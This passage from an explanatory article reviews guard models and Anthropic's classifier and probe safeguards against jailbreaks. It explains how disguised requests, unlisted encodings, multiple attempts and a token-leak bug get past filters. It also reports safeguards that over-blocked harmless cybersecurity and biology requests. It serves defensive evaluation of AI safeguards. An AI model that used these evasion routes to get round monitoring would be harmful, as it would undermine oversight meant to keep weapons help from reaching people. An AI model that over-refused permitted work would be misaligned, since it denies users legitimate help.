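| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 8% | 15% | 5% |
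| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 38% | 16% | 24% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest disguised requests of these four, but it had also missed the fewest plain ones. Disguise raised its share of misses by 8 points and each Qwen3Guard model's by 7. It may therefore outperform the smaller Qwen3Guard mainly because it handles Russian better, or because Oblakov and colleagues built this test themselves and used it during development. Qwen3Guard's developers may also have trained on some disguised text. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer requests once they were disguised, presumably because it flags more of any text in strange writing, including harmless text.

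Oblakov and colleagues couldn't get the guard to catch more disguised harmful requests without also flagging more disguised harmless ones, or to flag fewer harmless ones without missing more harmful ones. They tried six further rounds of training with added data and one with a different objective. One round cut false alarms in the keyboard test from 26.2% to 22.2%, but the share of disguised harmful requests missed in another check rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, so they did not adopt it. They tried this only with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had only 5% false alarms on disguised text, which suggests that a larger model can do better.

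### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Oblakov and colleagues say they did not test adaptive attacks, although the guard's weights are public. Results on a fixed list are weak evidence of how the guard would perform against an attacker who can keep trying, even one who uses only what is on the list.

The guard misses about 12% of harmful requests on average across the eight changes, but someone who always used informal rewriting would get 30.7% through. Someone who tried all eight on each request would need only one to pass. At least one version would pass for 66% of requests if the guard's errors on the different versions were independent, and for 31% if it always failed on the same requests. The published results don't show which figure is closer to the truth, though Oblakov and colleagues could calculate the actual rate from their data.

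An attacker can also look for a disguise that isn't on the list. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a guard that decoded several expected encodings before checking an AI agent's output for a secret. The guard stopped every case that used those encodings but missed every case that used an encoding the researchers had held back. *Reflex-Guard* decodes Base64 before classifying a prompt and reports detecting 100% of Base64 prompts, but that result doesn't show how well it detects encodings it doesn't decode. It also detected 100% of prompts with added gibberish. For prompts that hide a request in a harmless template, its developers had to lower the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 to get the best detection. An operator can't choose a threshold to suit each attack without knowing which attack is coming.

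An easy improvement would be to leave each disguise out of training in turn and test the guard on it. This would measure how well the guard handles disguises it wasn't trained on, but not how well it resists someone trying to beat it. To measure that, testers need to know how the defence works and have a fixed number of attempts. They should report the share of requests for which they find a version that passes the guard and that the language model still understands and answers, along with the guard's false positive rate.

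The characters-per-token filter has the same limitation, although it doesn't need a list of disguises. The ratio depends only on spelling, so the filter can't detect when someone replaces ordinary words with other ordinary words. "A prize draw that costs nothing to enter" has about 5 characters per token, more than most English text. Slang, code words and requests split over several innocent-looking messages also have normal ratios. Chinese homophones change the ratio very little, because 李姐 probably takes at most one token more than 理解. Even the single letters that Schulz and colleagues added to words may not lower the ratio enough. If "slottery" is split into "slot" and "tery", it has 4 characters per token, the same as the sentence about Tokyo.

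The filter may still be worth having in front of a guard model. In terms of the 2004 spam game, it makes ciphers and spaced-out letters harder for attackers to use, giving them more reason to use ordinary words, which guards have been trained on much more. An operator could also send flagged prompts to a larger guard, or restore the text and check it again, instead of blocking them all. That would do much less harm to someone who has only pasted in code.

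## Anthropic's classifiers that read the whole exchange

Character counts and guards trained on disguised prompts both have to detect a disguise before the language model answers. A system that also checks the answer can still block an attack if it misses the disguise, because the attacker gains nothing until the model has written something useful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, built such a system to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

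### Two separate classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the "constitution" as a list of rules about what a model may discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and versions that used known jailbreaks.

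Anthropic trained two classifiers on synthetic data. One checked the request. The other read only the answer and, after every token, estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, so the system could stop the model mid-sentence.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. People offered a reward for breaking the system found one universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field.

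*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported that this design has a weakness, because a classifier may be unable to understand an answer without seeing the request that explains it. Government testers from the US and the UK had already evaded the classifiers with disguised text. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that one of their findings led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than apply a patch that would have stopped only that attack.

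### Judging the answer together with the request

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks the request and the answer so far together every few tokens. An answer such as "yes, but use half as much of the second one" could be about a cake or about something dangerous, depending on the request.

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack them. The testers received eight questions about such weapons and looked for one method that would get all of them answered. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. Language models graded the answers against a checklist based on what an unguarded model had written. A method succeeded on a question if the answer earned at least half the unguarded model's score, and a method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions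 counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old design. Four of these worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier, one of which worked on all eight questions. Its discoverer reported spending 100 hours on it.

The exchange classifier had no special training. Cunningham and colleagues took the type of classifier they had been using for requests and gave it the answers as well. This makes it more likely that seeing the request and answer together helped. But the old design used a smaller model to read the answers, so part of the improvement may have come from using a larger one. Giving the larger model the answers without the requests would have separated the two effects.

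### A cheap first stage

Running the larger model on every answer made the exchange classifier use 50% more compute than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the smaller classifier because it sends flagged exchanges to the larger one instead of refusing them immediately.

Suppose the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3. Running the small one on everything and the large one only on the 10% that it flags uses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange, compared with 3 for running the large one on everything. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this two-stage setup cut the compute used by the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. Testers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before.

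An attack that the first stage doesn't flag never reaches the second, as in *PGuard*'s two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their own collection, but this is reassuring only for similar attacks.

### Probes inside the protected model

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. The probe gives each of these numbers a weight and adds them up, much as a simple spam filter adds up the weights of words:

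*P*(harmful) = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

The *a* terms are the activations from all the layers at one token, the *w* terms and *b* are learned, and σ is the logistic function. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

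One odd token can produce a very high score by chance, so during training the probe averages its raw scores over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 20, the average is −2.5, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.08.

The training labels are also a problem because each one applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that sentence a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the places where the probe's score is high. If one place scores −3 and another scores 3, the first gets about 0.25% of the weight and the second gets the rest. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with little penalty and learn mainly from what follows.

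### Why a probe may see through a disguise

A small stand-alone guard may be unable to decode a string that the larger model can, but a probe, like the guard in *PGuard*, uses the larger model's own activations. If the model can decode a disguised request well enough to answer it, those activations must contain the meaning in some form. The theorem of Ball and colleagues doesn't rule out detection by a probe, because it covers only filters without access to the model's internals.

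A probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights learned from examples, and can detect only what such a sum can pick out. A disguised request might produce different activations from the same request in plain English. Li and colleagues found that models could read some broken words but often failed to refuse requests containing them, which suggests that a model can understand a request without treating it as harmful.

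Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible, but the published tests don't check it directly by comparing a probe and a separate guard on plain and disguised versions of the same requests.

The tests do show that probes work well in general. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose attacks were not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe on all layers. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger one, but it also flagged more harmless scientific questions. Because the attacks were recorded, the testers could not adapt them to the probe.

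Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the small classifier's did, so the probe evidently uses some information that the separate classifiers miss. It is unclear whether that information has anything to do with disguise.

In the final system, the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The decision then depends on both raw scores:

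final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The classifier can correct the probe's false alarms. Suppose the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so with a threshold of 0, the system would let the model answer.

### Results against the earlier systems

The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the old pair of classifiers.

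| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

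Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody in the reward programme found a method that worked on all eight questions. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. But these numbers are small. If the two systems were equally robust and the 14 vulnerabilities had fallen at random among all the attempts, the final system would still have had about a 15% chance of getting at most one.

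The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the same calculation gives a chance of between 4% and 5%. So the evidence is fairly good that reading the whole exchange helps, but weak that the probe made the system harder to break.

Attempts are also a rough unit. Testers of the final system made nearly two a minute, so many were probably small variations on one another. In the last two rounds, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, paid more for universal methods and gave testers sample questions with their checklists. Better-informed testers should find more vulnerabilities, so the table may understate the improvement.

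The final version had a refusal rate of 0.05% on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but the baseline is the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper, which came from a different implementation. The old design in the table refused 0.073%, and compared with that, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

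The saving in compute is much clearer. The final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the old pair and about a fortieth as much as the first exchange classifier. Anthropic says running it on Claude Opus 4 traffic adds about 1% more compute.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much disguising text reduces the accuracy of the model's answers. They gave Claude Opus 4 the questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and physics at about doctoral level. The model answered 74.2% correctly when the questions and answers were in plain text. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% with two methods that disguised both the request and the answer and had been used to get past the old classifiers.

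The raw scores understate the loss, because each question has four options and guessing would give 25%. In plain text, the model scored 49.2 points above guessing. It kept 7.3 of those points under the first disguise, or about 15%, and 24 points under the second, or about half.

Errors also accumulate over a series of questions. Sharma and colleagues focus on people without expert knowledge, who would need many correct answers in a row and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Suppose someone needs correct answers to eight questions as hard as those in GPQA. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all eight right is about 9% at the model's normal accuracy, 1 in 300 at 49% accuracy and 1 in 8,400 at 32.3%.

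A classifier can therefore be useful without recognising every disguise. If it catches all the light ones, the attacker has to use a heavy one, and the model then has to decode the request, solve the problem and encode the answer at the same time, so its answer will probably be wrong. Spammers in the 2004 game faced a similar trade-off, because disguising an advertisement made it harder for customers to read. The reward programme already accounts for some of this loss of quality, since a vague answer that got past the classifier earned too few points to count.

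The protection is uneven, however. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the two methods differed a lot in how much they reduced accuracy, so attackers can probably find others that reduce it less. An attacker who knows enough to check the answers could also keep asking until one was right. The figures are for one model from 2025. A more capable model may well lose less accuracy when working with disguised text, so the same classifier would protect it less well.

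### Tests by outsiders

The testers came from outside the company, but Anthropic chose the questions, wrote the grading procedure and counted the results. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers working separately found one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from several companies. Its first trends report found that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the safeguards were improving. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

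In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated technique had found universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. The January result, in which no universal jailbreak was found, is still informative about how much effort human testers needed, but it doesn't show that these classifiers will remain resistant.

The software around a classifier can also fail. In the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a bug that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

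### Other harms and other models

The refusal rate of 0.05% applies to a classifier for weapons of mass destruction, a subject few users ask about. Cybersecurity requests are harder to classify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with cybersecurity classifiers that it deliberately set to block many requests that were probably harmless.

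Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. A retrained classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also says the US government's testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

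Fable 5's biology safeguards were also too strict. When they block a question, the system switches to a less capable model to answer it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that reduced these switches by about 85%, which suggests that most of them had been unnecessary.

Probes are also limited because they need access to the protected model's activations. Anthropic has this access for Claude, and anyone can have it for a model with public weights. A company that uses someone else's model over the internet normally receives only text, so it can't add its own probe. A probe's weights also fit only the model whose activations it learned from, so developers have to train a new probe for each model.

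Developers can also use a model's understanding of a conversation by asking the model about it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude receives a short instruction after each answer and assesses whether the conversation was harmful. This takes little computation because the system still has the processed conversation in memory. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier had given high priority.

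A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking, but self-assessment only marks conversations for review, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it gives little information about disguises that both misread. Claude should be able to read any disguised request it has just answered, but a user who has persuaded it to answer may also have persuaded it that the request was harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the method can miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to evade the safeguards.
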